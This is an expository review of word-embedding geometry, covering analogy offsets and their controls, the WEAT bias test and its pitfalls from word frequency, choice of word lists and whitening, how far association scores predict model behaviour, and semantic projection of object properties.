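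An average cosine of 0.3 between offsets could still reflect a real regularity. If each offset is the sum of a part shared across the relation and an unrelated remainder, a cosine of 0.3 means that the shared part makes up 30% of the offset's squared length. A cosine of 0.3 is also large for a space of 300 dimensions, where two random directions have a cosine near zero.

But a common part may not encode the relation. Suppose that country names cluster in one region and capital cities in another. Every step from a country to a capital then points in roughly the same direction, including those from France to Beijing and from China to Paris. The vectors would distinguish countries from capitals without recording which capital belongs to which country.

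To tell these cases apart, Fournier and colleagues shuffled the second words within each relation and compared the cosines between true offsets with those between shuffled offsets. Their pairing consistency score is an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen cosine between true offsets is higher than one between shuffled offsets. A score of 0.5 means the correct pairing makes no difference. They computed the score for 40 relations with 50 word pairs each.

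| Type of relation | Average cosine, true offsets | Average cosine, shuffled offsets | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical endings | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Word formation | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Facts, such as capitals and animal sounds | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Word meaning, such as synonyms and antonyms | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

The regularity is strong for grammar and weak for facts about the world, where shuffling the pairs removes little of the parallelism. Randomly pairing words from two unrelated factual categories gave an average cosine of 0.260, higher than the 0.198 for true pairs. When both words of each pair were random, the average was zero, so the method itself does not create parallel offsets.

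The new score also changed which embeddings looked best. Numberbatch, which draws on a database of general knowledge as well as text, answered 36% of the questions about grammatical endings under the standard rule, against 69% for word2vec, but its pairing consistency was higher, at 0.924 against 0.851. Fournier and colleagues recommend giving up the standard test, though researchers still use it, sometimes alongside controls. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025), for example, includes scores based only on similarity to the question's words. Comparing offsets directly requires enough word pairs, which is a problem outside text. *[b] = [d]* (2026) looks for similar arithmetic among speech sounds, and direct comparison would have left it with 36 usable analogies out of 236 in one collection of recordings.

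### Why text statistics produce parallel offsets

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simple model of co-occurrence statistics that would produce regular offsets. In the model, each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not, female or male, plural or singular. Each attribute independently affects how often two words co-occur.

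In the simplest version, every attribute has two equally common values. Attribute k has a strength s_k between 0 and 1. It multiplies the co-occurrence of two words by 1 + s_k if they share its value and by 1 − s_k if they differ. Co-occurrence relative to chance is the product of these factors, so its logarithm, the PMI, is a sum with one term for each attribute.

Two attributes are enough to show how this produces analogies. Let royalty have a strength of 0.6, giving factors of 1.6 and 0.4, and let gender have a strength of 1/3, giving factors of 4/3 and 2/3. "King" and "queen" share royalty and differ in gender, so they occur together 1.6 × 2/3, or about 1.07, times as often as chance predicts. The full table of co-occurrence relative to chance is:

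| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **king** | 2.13 | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| **queen** | 1.07 | 2.13 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| **man** | 0.53 | 0.27 | 2.13 | 1.07 |
| **woman** | 0.27 | 0.53 | 1.07 | 2.13 |

Dividing the row for "king" by the row for "man" gives 4, 4, ¼, ¼. Dividing the row for "queen" by the row for "woman" gives the same four numbers, because gender cancels and only royalty is left. Taking logarithms turns equal ratios into equal differences, so in the PMI table "king" minus "man" equals "queen" minus "woman". Without the logarithm the differences don't match, since "king" minus "man" begins with 1.6 and 0.8, while "queen" minus "woman" begins with 0.8 and 1.6.

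The word vectors follow from the same sum. Give each word a value of +1 or −1 for royalty, r, and for gender, g, with +1 for royal and for female. For words i and j, the PMI is then

PMI_ij = constant + γ_r r_i r_j + γ_g g_i g_j, where γ = ½ log((1 + s)/(1 − s)).

Here γ is 0.69 for royalty and 0.35 for gender. Apart from the constant, this is the dot product of vectors whose coordinates are √γ_r · r and √γ_g · g:

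- king = (0.83, −0.59)
- queen = (0.83, 0.59)
- man = (−0.83, −0.59)
- woman = (−0.83, 0.59)

Subtracting man from king gives (1.66, 0), and adding woman gives (0.83, 0.59), the vector for queen. The constant adds at most one coordinate, which cancels in the subtraction because it has the same value for every word.

The argument works for any number of attributes of any strength. In simulations with eight attributes, and so 256 possible words, Korchinski and colleagues got every analogy right once the vectors had eight dimensions, even when the question's own words were allowed as answers. Co-occurrence ratios without the logarithm give nearly exact analogies only if the attributes are weak and similar in strength and the vectors have few dimensions. The logarithm also gave better analogies on Wikipedia.

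Real language meets these assumptions only roughly. Few of the possible combinations of attributes have a word, and "bank" has several unrelated meanings. Missing words turn out to matter little. In a simulation with twelve attributes, keeping only 15% of the words and adding random noise to the co-occurrences left the analogies largely intact. Korchinski and colleagues accept that ambiguous words and attributes arranged in hierarchies need a richer model. (Karkada and colleagues extend the approach to attributes that vary continuously, such as the time of year.)

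The exact parallelogram is therefore an ideal. Measured offsets with an average cosine of 0.3 are far from it, but this is expected if the words in each pair differ in a shared attribute and also in many ways specific to that pair. For example, "queen" is also a chess piece and a kind of bee. If the model is right about the shared part, the offset should hardly depend on sentences that contain both related words. This prediction is easier to test.

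### When related words never appear together

Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, tested whether vectors pick up the relation between countries and capitals from sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". For each relation they studied, they deleted such sentences from a copy of a collection of English web text of about three billion words, then trained new word2vec vectors on that copy.

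In the mildest version, they removed every sentence containing both words of a pair, such as Lisbon and Portugal. In the harshest, they removed every sentence containing any two words from the relation's whole list, so Lisbon no longer shared a sentence with Portugal, Egypt or Cairo. Removing sentences also makes the words rarer, which alone could lower the scores, so in another version they replaced each deleted sentence with two others, each containing only one of the words.

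With the harshest deletion and replacement, average accuracy on six kinds of factual and family question fell from 51.9% to 42.7%.

| Relation | Original text | No two listed words in the same sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Family words, such as king and queen | 91.1% | 72.9% |
| Common capitals | 61.7% | 51.6% |
| Capitals of the world | 49.4% | 33.6% |
| Nationalities | 86.4% | 83.1% |

Performance fell, especially on the less familiar capitals, but most of the ability remained. On a second set of twenty relations, the average fell only from 18.3% to 16.0%.

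The attribute model explains why. "King" differs from "queen" in its co-occurrence with every word that has a gender, not just with "queen". In the model with eight attributes, each word has exactly one counterpart that differs from it only in gender, so deleting all such pairs changes one of the 256 entries in each word's row of the table. The pattern that separates male words from female ones barely changes, because it depends on the whole table. In the four-word example above, the same deletion would change a quarter of the entries, so the explanation requires a large vocabulary.

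Korchinski and colleagues tested this by removing the co-occurrence of each pair in a relation from the Wikipedia table, and performance on analogies fell very little. The scores that remained in Chiang and colleagues' deletion experiment are less clear evidence than they look, because the experiment used the standard test, in which a correct answer may depend more on closeness than on the offset. Still, those answers did not depend on the sentences that state the relation.

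### Parallelograms and human judgement

If the geometry matches how people understand analogies, then people should prefer analogies whose offsets are closer to parallel. In 1973, long before word2vec, Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed that concepts are points in a mental space and that people solve an analogy by completing a parallelogram. A large study in 2020 cast doubt on their proposal, because similarity to C, the analogy's third term, predicted people's answers better than the parallelogram did.

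Liu, Marjieh and colleagues suspected that people recognize good analogies better than they produce them (*Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, 2026). They collected answers to 846 analogy questions from six language models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, to compare with the human answers from 2020. About 390 people then rated how similar the two relations were in each of 4,048 completed analogies. They rated the answers of five of the six models higher than the human ones, by less than 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The advantage disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers.

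In one study of analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to D", a language model's answer for D tended to beat the human one when its GloVe offset from C was closer to parallel with the offset from A to B. Answers more similar to C did slightly worse. This is evidence that the parallelogram captures something about what people mean by a good analogy. A nearest-neighbour rule could not have produced this evidence, because it comes from ratings of the relation. But across individual analogies, the cosine between the two offsets correlated with the ratings at only 0.19, which corresponds to less than 4% of the variation.

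Similarity to C also remained the better overall predictor of which words people and models produce. Liu and colleagues point out that this comparison uses average rank, which a few very poor predictions can strongly affect. For human answers, 1% of the words accounted for half of the parallelogram's average rank. The parallelogram's top 32 candidates included more of the words people had given than the top 32 by similarity to C.

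In the same experiment, Liu and colleagues could inspect the internal vectors of four of the language models. The offsets between these vectors predicted human ratings much less well than the offsets in GloVe, with standardized effects between 0.03 and 0.09, against 0.19 for GloVe. A language model can therefore produce good analogies without visible parallelograms in its own vectors.

### Comparing the arrangements of distant domains

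A parallelogram requires two offsets to point in the same direction. A weaker kind of similarity requires only that two sets of concepts have the same internal arrangement, just as a map matches a town despite differences in position and scale. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) looked for this similarity between domains that are far apart in a language model's space. They first compared words for water with temperatures, mainly in Gemma 2 2B.

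To get a vector for a concept, Cowley and colleagues averaged the model's internal vectors over texts that feature it, subtracted the average over texts that don't, and scaled the result to length one. The 18 water words formed three series from cold to hot. One ran from "icy water" to "boiling water", and the others included words such as "ice", "snow", "rain" and "steam". Within each series, they took the offset from each colder word to each warmer one, which gave 49 offsets in all. Each corresponded to an offset between two temperatures. For example, the offset from "icy water" to "boiling water" corresponded to the offset from 1 °C to 100 °C.

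They then computed the cosine distance between every two water offsets, and separately between every two temperature offsets, which gave two lists of 1,176 distances. The rank correlation between the lists, which measures how similarly they order the pairs of offsets, was 0.62 at the model's tenth layer.

The water offsets hardly matched their temperature counterparts (average cosine 0.07), so adding the step from "icy water" to "boiling water" to the vector for 1 °C would not give the vector for 100 °C. Even within a domain, the offsets pointed in largely different directions, with average cosines of 0.16 for water and 0.24 for temperature, so the model has no single direction for "warmer".

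To judge the correlation of 0.62, Cowley and colleagues built a permutation null by shuffling which water word went with which temperature 5,000 times and recalculating the correlation each time. The shuffled correlations averaged 0.31 rather than zero because many of the offsets share an endpoint. The offsets from "ice" to "fog" and from "ice" to "steam" both subtract the vector for "ice", so they resemble each other regardless of what "ice" means. If the three word vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other, the cosine between these two offsets is exactly 0.5. Under the same conditions, the cosine is −0.5 when one offset ends where the other begins.

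Shuffling the words doesn't change which offsets share an endpoint, so both lists keep this pattern under any pairing. If all the concepts in each domain were at right angles to one another, the two lists would be identical, and the correlation would be 1 for every pairing, true or shuffled. A high score therefore can't be interpreted without comparing it with the scores from shuffled pairings. For temperature, 95% of the shuffles scored below 0.41, so 0.62 is well above what shuffled pairings usually produce.

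The same study compared professions, matching, for example, doctor, patient and clinic with lawyer, client and law firm. The correlation for medicine and law was 0.84, much higher than for water and temperature, but about 15% of shuffled pairings gave a correlation at least as high. Only two of the ten pairs of professions passed the test.

Cowley and colleagues got mixed results when they tested three metaphors. For "argument is war", they paired eleven war concepts with argument concepts, such as "attack" with "criticise" and "surrender" with "concede", using texts that kept each word to its literal sense. The arrangements of the two sets agreed more than shuffled ones at all four layers tested, in Gemma and in two larger models, OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen3-32B. The same was true of "importance is size". The result for "ideas are food" was fragile, and at Gemma's tenth layer it was no longer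 significant after they removed one pair, "swallow" and "accept", because its vectors had failed a separate check on whether they represented the concepts.

Cowley and colleagues conclude that models encode these relations in the arrangement of concepts and not in a shared direction. For the metaphors, however, their results suggest a weak shared direction as well. The cosines between corresponding offsets were low, between 0.07 and 0.25, but at every layer of Gemma they were above the range that 95% of shuffles produced.

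All of this depends on a pairing the researchers chose in advance. They assigned fog to 10 °C, a puddle to 12 °C and steam to 105 °C, and decided that "stronghold" corresponds to "conviction". The null tests whether this pairing does better than random ones, not whether it is the best, and the researchers didn't have the computing budget to try every pairing.

Random pairings are also easy to beat in domains that have an order. Shuffling the water words destroys their order from cold to hot, so any two scales that run from low to high might match better than the shuffled pairs. The temperature texts also repeated a few fixed sentences, such as "The thermometer reads about 20°C", and changed only the number, so the offsets between temperatures may largely be offsets between numbers. Comparing the water words with prices or ages would show whether the agreement is specific to temperature. "Argument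 is war" is less open to this objection, because its concepts do not form a scale.

Cowley and colleagues suggest that matching arrangements let a model compare distant domains through a simple mapping. They did not intervene on a model to test whether it makes such comparisons, leaving that to later work.

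## Stereotypes measured by word association

In word2vec vectors, the analogy "man is to woman as doctor is to nurse" holds much as "man is to woman as king is to queen" does. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) gives it as an example of a stereotype in embeddings. But the search for the word that completes an analogy can't return "doctor", which is in the question, so it may return a close neighbour such as "nurse" even if the vectors barely connect doctors with men. Measuring the associations directly is better because it avoids this problem.

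The usual method is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), introduced by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which psychologists time people as they sort words or pictures. Most people sort faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairing is reversed. WEAT uses cosines between word vectors instead of reaction times.

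### How the test works

The test needs four lists of words. Two target lists, X and Y, name the things to compare, such as flowers and insects. Two attribute lists, A and B, name the qualities, such as pleasant and unpleasant. The association of a single target word w is

s(w, A, B) = (mean cosine of w with the words in A) − (mean cosine of w with the words in B).

Here is a miniature version with invented cosines:

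| | love | peace | filth | poison | Association s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **rose** | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| **tulip** | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **moth** | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| **wasp** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

The flowers average 0.15 and the insects −0.05, a difference of 0.20. The effect size divides this difference by the standard deviation of s over all the target words:

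d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together).

The standard deviation is 0.112, so d is about 1.8. The maximum value of d is 2, which occurs when all the words in X share one value of s and all the words in Y share another.

A permutation test then estimates how likely such a result would be by chance. It pools the target words, splits them into two equal groups in every possible way (or in many random ways), and counts how often the difference is larger than the real one. No split of the four words gives a larger difference than flowers against insects, but there are only six splits, which is too few to rule out chance, whereas two lists of eight words would allow 12,870.

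### Results beside human data

Caliskan and colleagues used published GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words and word-pieces of web text. They took their word lists from earlier IAT studies, which limited their freedom to pick words that would give the expected answer. Flowers were more pleasant than insects, with an effect size of 1.50, and musical instruments were more pleasant than weapons. European-American names were more pleasant than African-American ones. Three gender tests had these results:

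| Association | People tested | Effect size in people | Effect size in GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male names with career, female names with family | 38,797 | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Male terms with mathematics, female terms with the arts | 28,108 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Male terms with science, female terms with the arts | 83 | 1.47 | 1.24 |

All three associations have the same direction in people and in GloVe, but their sizes are not comparable. Caliskan and colleagues warned that the "subjects" of WEAT are words, so its effect size measures a difference relative to the variation among words, not among people. GloVe's 1.81 doesn't mean that its vectors are two and a half times as biased as the public. The association that was weakest in people was also the strongest in GloVe.

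Other researchers soon adapted the test. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) puts the words into simple sentences such as "This is a…" and compares sentence embeddings. Other versions cover contextual embeddings, images, speech and video. Social scientists have used the method to trace stereotypes through 200 years of books and across 25 languages. This wide use makes it more important to know which features of the vectors, apart from stereotypes, can change the score.

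### The choice of words

Ethayarajh and colleagues showed how much can depend on the attribute words. They compared pairs of everyday words using a single male word and a single female word as attributes:

| Targets | Attributes | Difference in association | Effect size | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| door, curtain | masculine, feminine | 0.021 | 2 | "door" is more male |
| door, curtain | woman, man | 0.071 | 2 | "door" is more female |
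| dog, cat | masculine, feminine | 0.063 | 2 | "dog" is more male |
| dog, cat | womanly, manly | 0.001 | 2 | "dog" is more female |

When each target list has one word, the effect size is always 2 or −2. The standard deviation of the two words' associations is half the difference between them, so dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives 2 or −2, however small the difference is. Differences of 0.063 and 0.001 therefore get the same score.

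Ethayarajh and colleagues also called these results highly significant, with p-values of zero. That part of the criticism is weak because two words allow only two arrangements. The p-value is zero only because the original formula counts arrangements that score strictly higher than the real one. Counting the real arrangement too, as is usual, gives a p-value of 0.5. The standard lists have at least six words each, so a single odd word has less influence and the permutation test has more arrangements to compare.

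Longer word lists reduce the problem but don't remove it. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) reports that the lists are usually small and that many studies include no neutral words for comparison. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) used much larger attribute lists, taken from a dictionary that psychologists use to classify words. European-American names again came out as more pleasant than African-American ones, so that result doesn't depend on the original choice of pleasant and unpleasant words. Male and female names showed no clear difference in sentiment.

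Translation can also change what a word list measures. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, rewrote the Spanish version of WEAT because it was too literal. "Amy", an ordinary name in the English list, is rare and sounds upper-class in Spanish. The Spanish nouns for the sciences and the arts, such as "geometría" and "novela", are nearly all grammatically feminine, which by itself draws their vectors closer to other feminine words.

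### Word frequency

The frequency of the attribute words can shift the score because cosine ignores the length of a vector. In word2vec and GloVe, a word's squared length rises roughly in line with the logarithm of its frequency. Suppose a common pleasant word has a vector of length 12 and a rarer unpleasant word has one of length 10. A target vector of length 1 whose dot product with each is 6 is neutral by the dot product, the measure that training fits. But its cosines are 0.5 and 0.6, so its association is −0.1. Another target of length 1, whose dot products are both 3, is also neutral but has an association of −0.05. On WEAT, the second target would score as more pleasant than the first, although the statistics of the text place neither target closer to one attribute than to the other.

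Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, for word2vec under idealized conditions, a neutral word gets an association of zero only if the two attribute words are equally frequent. This matters little for gender, because "man" and "woman" or "boy" and "girl" are about equally common. There is less reason to expect pleasant and unpleasant words to be equally common.

The frequency of the target words also matters, and in one study it accounted for most of an apparently important finding. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. They trained word2vec on a mixture of tweets from all the areas, then continued training separately on 500,000 tweets from each one. They used the resulting vectors to compute a WEAT score for each area, which measured how much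 more strongly European-American names were associated with pleasantness than African-American names were. They repeated the procedure five times and averaged the scores.

The scores correlated with five measures related to racial animus, including average IAT results and residential segregation. The table gives the standardized strength of each relationship, first without controls and then with different sets of controls. The standard controls were poverty, population, population density, education, the rural share of households and census division.

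| Controls | Implicit bias (IAT) | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.23 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| Standard controls | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
| Black share of population | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Relative frequency of Black names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

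All ten figures in the first two rows are statistically significant, and none in the last row is. The negative signs should already have raised suspicion, since they mean that scores were less anti-Black in areas with more racial resentment.

Van Loon and colleagues attribute this result to word frequency. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency near each other. Rare names therefore end up closer to negative words, regardless of what people write about those who have them. Tweets from places where few Black Americans live contain few distinctively Black names, so the WEAT score is higher there.

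They call the detected bias "a complete methodological artifact", which slightly overstates their results. The coefficient for segregation shrank only from −0.19 to −0.12, the same value it had with the standard controls, and a result that isn't significant may still differ from zero. But the other four coefficients shrank by more than half, and a long list of ordinary demographic controls had not revealed the problem, so a study that used only those controls would have looked sound.

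### Associations that cancel

WEAT can also miss associations, because it detects only differences between the groups the researcher chose. If a researcher grouped the rose with the wasp and the tulip with the moth in the miniature example, both groups would average 0.05 and the effect size would be zero. Yet the rose would still be clearly associated with pleasant words and the wasp with unpleasant ones.

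The effect size also doesn't reflect associations that all the targets share. Adding 0.3 to all four associations would make every word strongly pleasant but leave the effect size at 1.8. Similarly, if every occupation were more strongly associated with male words than with female ones, a comparison of engineers with nurses would not show it. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, call this shared association a skew, as opposed to a stereotype, and prove that it doesn't affect WEAT's effect size.

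They also gave an example from BERT in which comparing "footballer" and "bishop" with "hairdresser" and "sociologist" produced an effect size of 1.73. They then swapped "bishop" for "lawmaker" and "sociologist" for "nurse", which they described as having more extreme associations, and reported an effect size of nearly zero. That figure and the description of the words can't both be right, because the effect size for groups of two is at least 1 whenever both words in one group lean further towards male terms than both words in the other. The proof doesn't depend on this example.

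Schröder and colleagues conclude that a high WEAT score is a sure sign of bias but a low score means little. The regional study shows an exception to the first claim, since rare names can produce a high score by themselves. The warning about low scores still holds, and it matters most when researchers use WEAT to show that they have removed a bias, because they are then hoping for a score of zero. Schröder and colleagues propose replacing WEAT with a score that averages the absolute size of each word's lean, so that opposite leans can't cancel.

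### Recalibration by whitening

Anisotropy may distort WEAT too, because WEAT is built from cosines. The distortion occurs when crowding affects the cosines of some words more than others. If crowding shifts and compresses every cosine equally, the WEAT score stays the same, because WEAT removes the shift by subtracting and the compression by dividing.

Ono and colleagues measured how much this matters by running the ten standard tests on seven models, before and after whitening the vectors to equalize their spread. Whitening changed whether 22 of the 70 results (31%) were significant at the 5% level. Twelve lost significance and ten gained it. Some of the largest shifts appear below, along with two results that stayed significant. SimCSE-RoBERTa is the counterpart of SimCSE-BERT built from RoBERTa.

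| Test | Model | Effect size, before → after | Significant, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments more pleasant than weapons | GPT-2 | −0.87 → 1.05 | no → yes |
| Instruments more pleasant than weapons | SimCSE-RoBERTa | 1.47 → 0.15 | yes → no |
| European-American names more pleasant than African-American | GloVe | 0.95 → 0.24 | yes → no |
| European-American names more pleasant than African-American | BERT | 0.55 → −0.30 | yes → no |
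| European-American names more pleasant than African-American | SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.73 → 0.93 | yes → yes |
| Male names with career, female with family | word2vec | 1.89 → 1.81 | yes → yes |
| Mathematics more male than the arts | word2vec | 0.97 → 0.09 | yes → no |
| Mathematics more male than the arts | SimCSE-BERT | 0.47 → 1.18 | no → yes |

Eight of the twelve results that lost significance came from the three tests of racial associations. Results that gained significance were most common in the tests of flowers, insects, instruments and weapons. An uncorrected score can therefore be too high or too low.

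The 31% figure is a rough measure of how much the results changed. Some results crossed the 5% significance threshold after a modest change, such as SimCSE-BERT's score on one race test, which fell from 0.50 to 0.32. Others changed a lot without crossing it. Crowding also predicts the changes poorly. RoBERTa's vectors are among the most crowded, yet only one of its ten results changed, while word2vec's are the least crowded and three changed.

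To judge whether the whitened score is more accurate than the original, we need to know the right answer independently. For instruments and weapons we do, because hardly anyone finds weapons more pleasant, so GPT-2's original score of −0.87 is surely wrong. Whitening corrected that score, but by the same standard it spoiled SimCSE-RoBERTa's, which had been right. For racial associations, there is no agreed answer for a given model. GloVe's cosines match human ratings of word similarity better after whitening, but this doesn't settle which race score is right, because those ratings don't involve the names in the race tests.

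Word frequency might explain why the race scores fell. Embeddings separate common words from rare ones, and whitening shrinks the directions in which vectors vary most, so it could be removing the frequency effect that van Loon and colleagues found. It could equally be removing a real association that lies along those directions. Ono and colleagues tested neither possibility and say the reason for the pattern is unclear. They also used a smaller set of GloVe vectors than the 2017 study, so the drop from 0.95 to 0.24 does not directly retest the original finding. They advise reporting both scores and caution against citing the results that disappeared as evidence that models are less biased.

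### Do the scores predict behaviour?

Caliskan and colleagues devised WEAT to show that text contains the associations that psychologists find in people. Later researchers used it as a predictor, assuming that software built on embeddings with high scores would treat people unfairly and that lowering the scores would help.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested this assumption on hundreds of trained models. They started with word2vec and a similar method, fastText, in English and Spanish. They made versions with more and less bias, either by removing some of the sentences that fit or contradict a stereotype before training, or by pushing chosen words together or apart afterwards. They then measured each version with WEAT, built an application on it, and measured how unequally the application performed. One application detected hate speech, and the other worked out whom a pronoun refers to,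 as in "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", where a biased system does worse if "he" becomes "she".

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that WEAT scores and bias measured in applications had a moderately high correlation in a handful of conditions, but no correlation or a negative one in most. They advised researchers to test applications directly and not to rely on WEAT.

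In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) noticed that the two measures in this comparison often concerned different stereotypes. The WEAT lists linked men and women with mathematics and the arts, while the pronoun test concerned physicians and secretaries. They repeated the English experiments with 45 versions of the embeddings and took the WEAT words from the data used to test each application.

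| WEAT words | Application | Rank correlation between WEAT and the application's bias |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations from the pronoun test, with "he", "him", "she", "her" | Pronouns | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Standard WEAT lists for gender | Pronouns | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Words drawn from the hate-speech data | Hate speech | −0.23 to 0.33 |

For pronouns, then, the earlier failure came largely from the mismatch. Katô and Miyao altered the embeddings and the application's behaviour changed with them, so the high correlations are also evidence that the application uses these associations. But they altered the embeddings using the same occupations they later measured, plus similar words. A strong correlation is also easier to get across such a deliberately wide range than among embeddings trained in the ordinary way. A score of zero did not mean fair behaviour, because the pronoun system still did better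 on stereotypical sentences, by about 0.1 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. The remaining gap may come from the text used to train the system to resolve pronouns.

Even with matched words, the prediction failed for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that the task is too far from the meaning of single words, since a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hateful. Resolving a pronoun, by contrast, requires a system to connect "he" or "she" with an occupation, which is almost exactly what the matched WEAT measures.

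In large language models, still more steps separate an association from an action. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight of them with Chilean surnames, some of which people in Santiago connect with the upper class. In one task, each model divided 100 points among possible schools or universities for someone with a given surname. In the other, it scored invented candidates for a job, a fellowship, an academic place or legal aid. Each candidate's qualifications stayed the same under different surnames.

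Seven of the eight models gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than common ones. All eight gave them more than rare surnames, so the unusualness of elite surnames does not fully explain the result. The size of this gap was a poor predictor of the models' decisions. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash had the largest gap, at 62 points, but its scores for candidates with elite and common surnames differed by only 0.01. In five models, the difference in decisions was practically zero by a standard set in advance. The correlation between association and decision was 0.20 across the eight models and 0.07 across 80 combinations of model and surname pair, and neither differs significantly from zero.

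Abdullah X measured associations by asking the models and never examined their vectors, so it did not test WEAT. With only eight models, the first correlation is very uncertain, and the decisions hardly varied with the surname, which left little variation for any association score to predict. The candidates also had clear evidence of merit, and a model given less evidence might rely more on the name. The experiment does show that a model can have a strong association without using it in a decision.

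### Describing the text itself

None of this counts against using WEAT to describe what people write, and some good outside evidence supports that use. Caliskan and colleagues used a single-word version to measure how strongly the names of 50 occupations leaned towards female terms in GloVe. The scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in official US statistics for 2015. The occupations ranked in much the same order with word2vec vectors trained on news articles. For 50 first names that both men and women have, the scores correlated at 0.84 with the percentage of people with each name who were women. Unlike a comparison with the IAT, these checks don't require equating cosines with reaction times.

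The choice of words is less of a worry when an algorithm makes it. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) presents a method that searches an embedding for associations between groups of names and other words, without needing a researcher to list suspected stereotypes first. The researchers showed crowdworkers the results from three embeddings, and the associations largely agreed with stereotypes that people recognize.

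The occupational figures also show why "bias" is an ambiguous name for the score. A text may associate nurses with women because most nurses are women, because its writers assume that nurses must be women, or for both reasons. The cosines are the same in each case, and Caliskan and colleagues accordingly describe some of the associations they found as simply accurate.

Ethayarajh and colleagues studied a separate question, whether the vectors reproduce the strength of an association in the text. They devised a measure, the dot product of a word's vector with a gender direction, and compared it with the value that the corpus statistics predict. On average, word2vec made most words no more gendered than they were in the text. But it exaggerated the association for words that are female or male by definition, such as "queen", and for stereotyped words such as "nurse".

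## Properties of objects, such as size and danger

WEAT scores a word by how much closer it is to one list of words than to another, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. In *Semantic Projection*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018) used nearly the same calculation to order everyday things by size, danger and other properties. They wanted to get around a limit of cosine similarity, which gives any two words a single score for overall likeness, while people's comparisons depend on the property they have in mind. For example, dolphins and alligators are similar in size, but alligators are much more dangerous.

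### Projecting words onto a line

The method subtracts the vector for "small" from the vector for "large", which gives a direction d. The score of a word w is then the length of its projection onto that direction:

score(w) = w·d / ‖d‖.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, with "small" at (1, 1) and "large" at (4, 5). Then d, the vector from "small" to "large", is (3, 4), and its length is 5.

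| | Vector | Projection onto the size line |
|---|---|---|
| **horse** | (3, 4) | (9 + 16)/5 = 5 |
| **tiger** | (7, 1) | (21 + 4)/5 = 5 |
| **mouse** | (2, 1) | (6 + 4)/5 = 2 |

In this made-up space, the horse is nearer to the mouse (3.2 units) than to the tiger (5 units), but the horse and the tiger fall at the same point on the size line.

A single pair of words gives an unreliable line, so Grand and colleagues used three words for each end ("large", "big", "huge" and "small", "little", "tiny") and averaged the nine possible differences. That average equals the mean of the "large" vectors minus the mean of the "small" ones, so a word's score is its average dot product with the three "large" words minus its average dot product with the three "small" words, divided by a constant. WEAT's association score is the same but uses cosines instead of dot products.

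The nine lines for a property agreed only moderately. On average, one line had a cosine of 0.533 with the mean of the other eight, compared with 0.095 with the mean line for a different property. This comparison overstates the agreement because lines for the same property share words, which raises their cosine, just as shared endpoints did in Cowley and colleagues' study. Even the nine lines from six vectors of equal length that are all equally similar to one another, and so have no direction for size, would give a cosine of 0.43.

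### Which properties the lines recover

The stronger evidence comes from comparing the embeddings with people's ratings. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, used GloVe vectors trained on about 42 billion words of web text. They tested 52 pairings of a category with a property, drawn from nine categories of things and 17 properties. For each pairing, 25 people rated the items in the category, usually 50, on a slider that ran, for example, from "small, little or tiny" to "large, big or huge".

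The median correlation between the projections and the average ratings was 0.47. In the median case, the projections put 65% of pairs in the same order as people did, where guessing would give 50%. Grand and colleagues built a permutation null by shuffling the items 10,000 times, and 32 of the 52 combinations beat it on both measures. The results varied a great deal between properties:

| Property | Correlation with human ratings |
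|---|---|
| Gender | first names 0.94, professions 0.92, sports 0.85, mythological creatures 0.82, clothing 0.81, animals 0.70 |
| Danger | weather 0.79, mythological creatures 0.72, cities 0.71, animals 0.60, professions 0.45, sports 0.38 |
| Size | mythological creatures 0.70, animals 0.67, US states 0.35, cities 0.14 |
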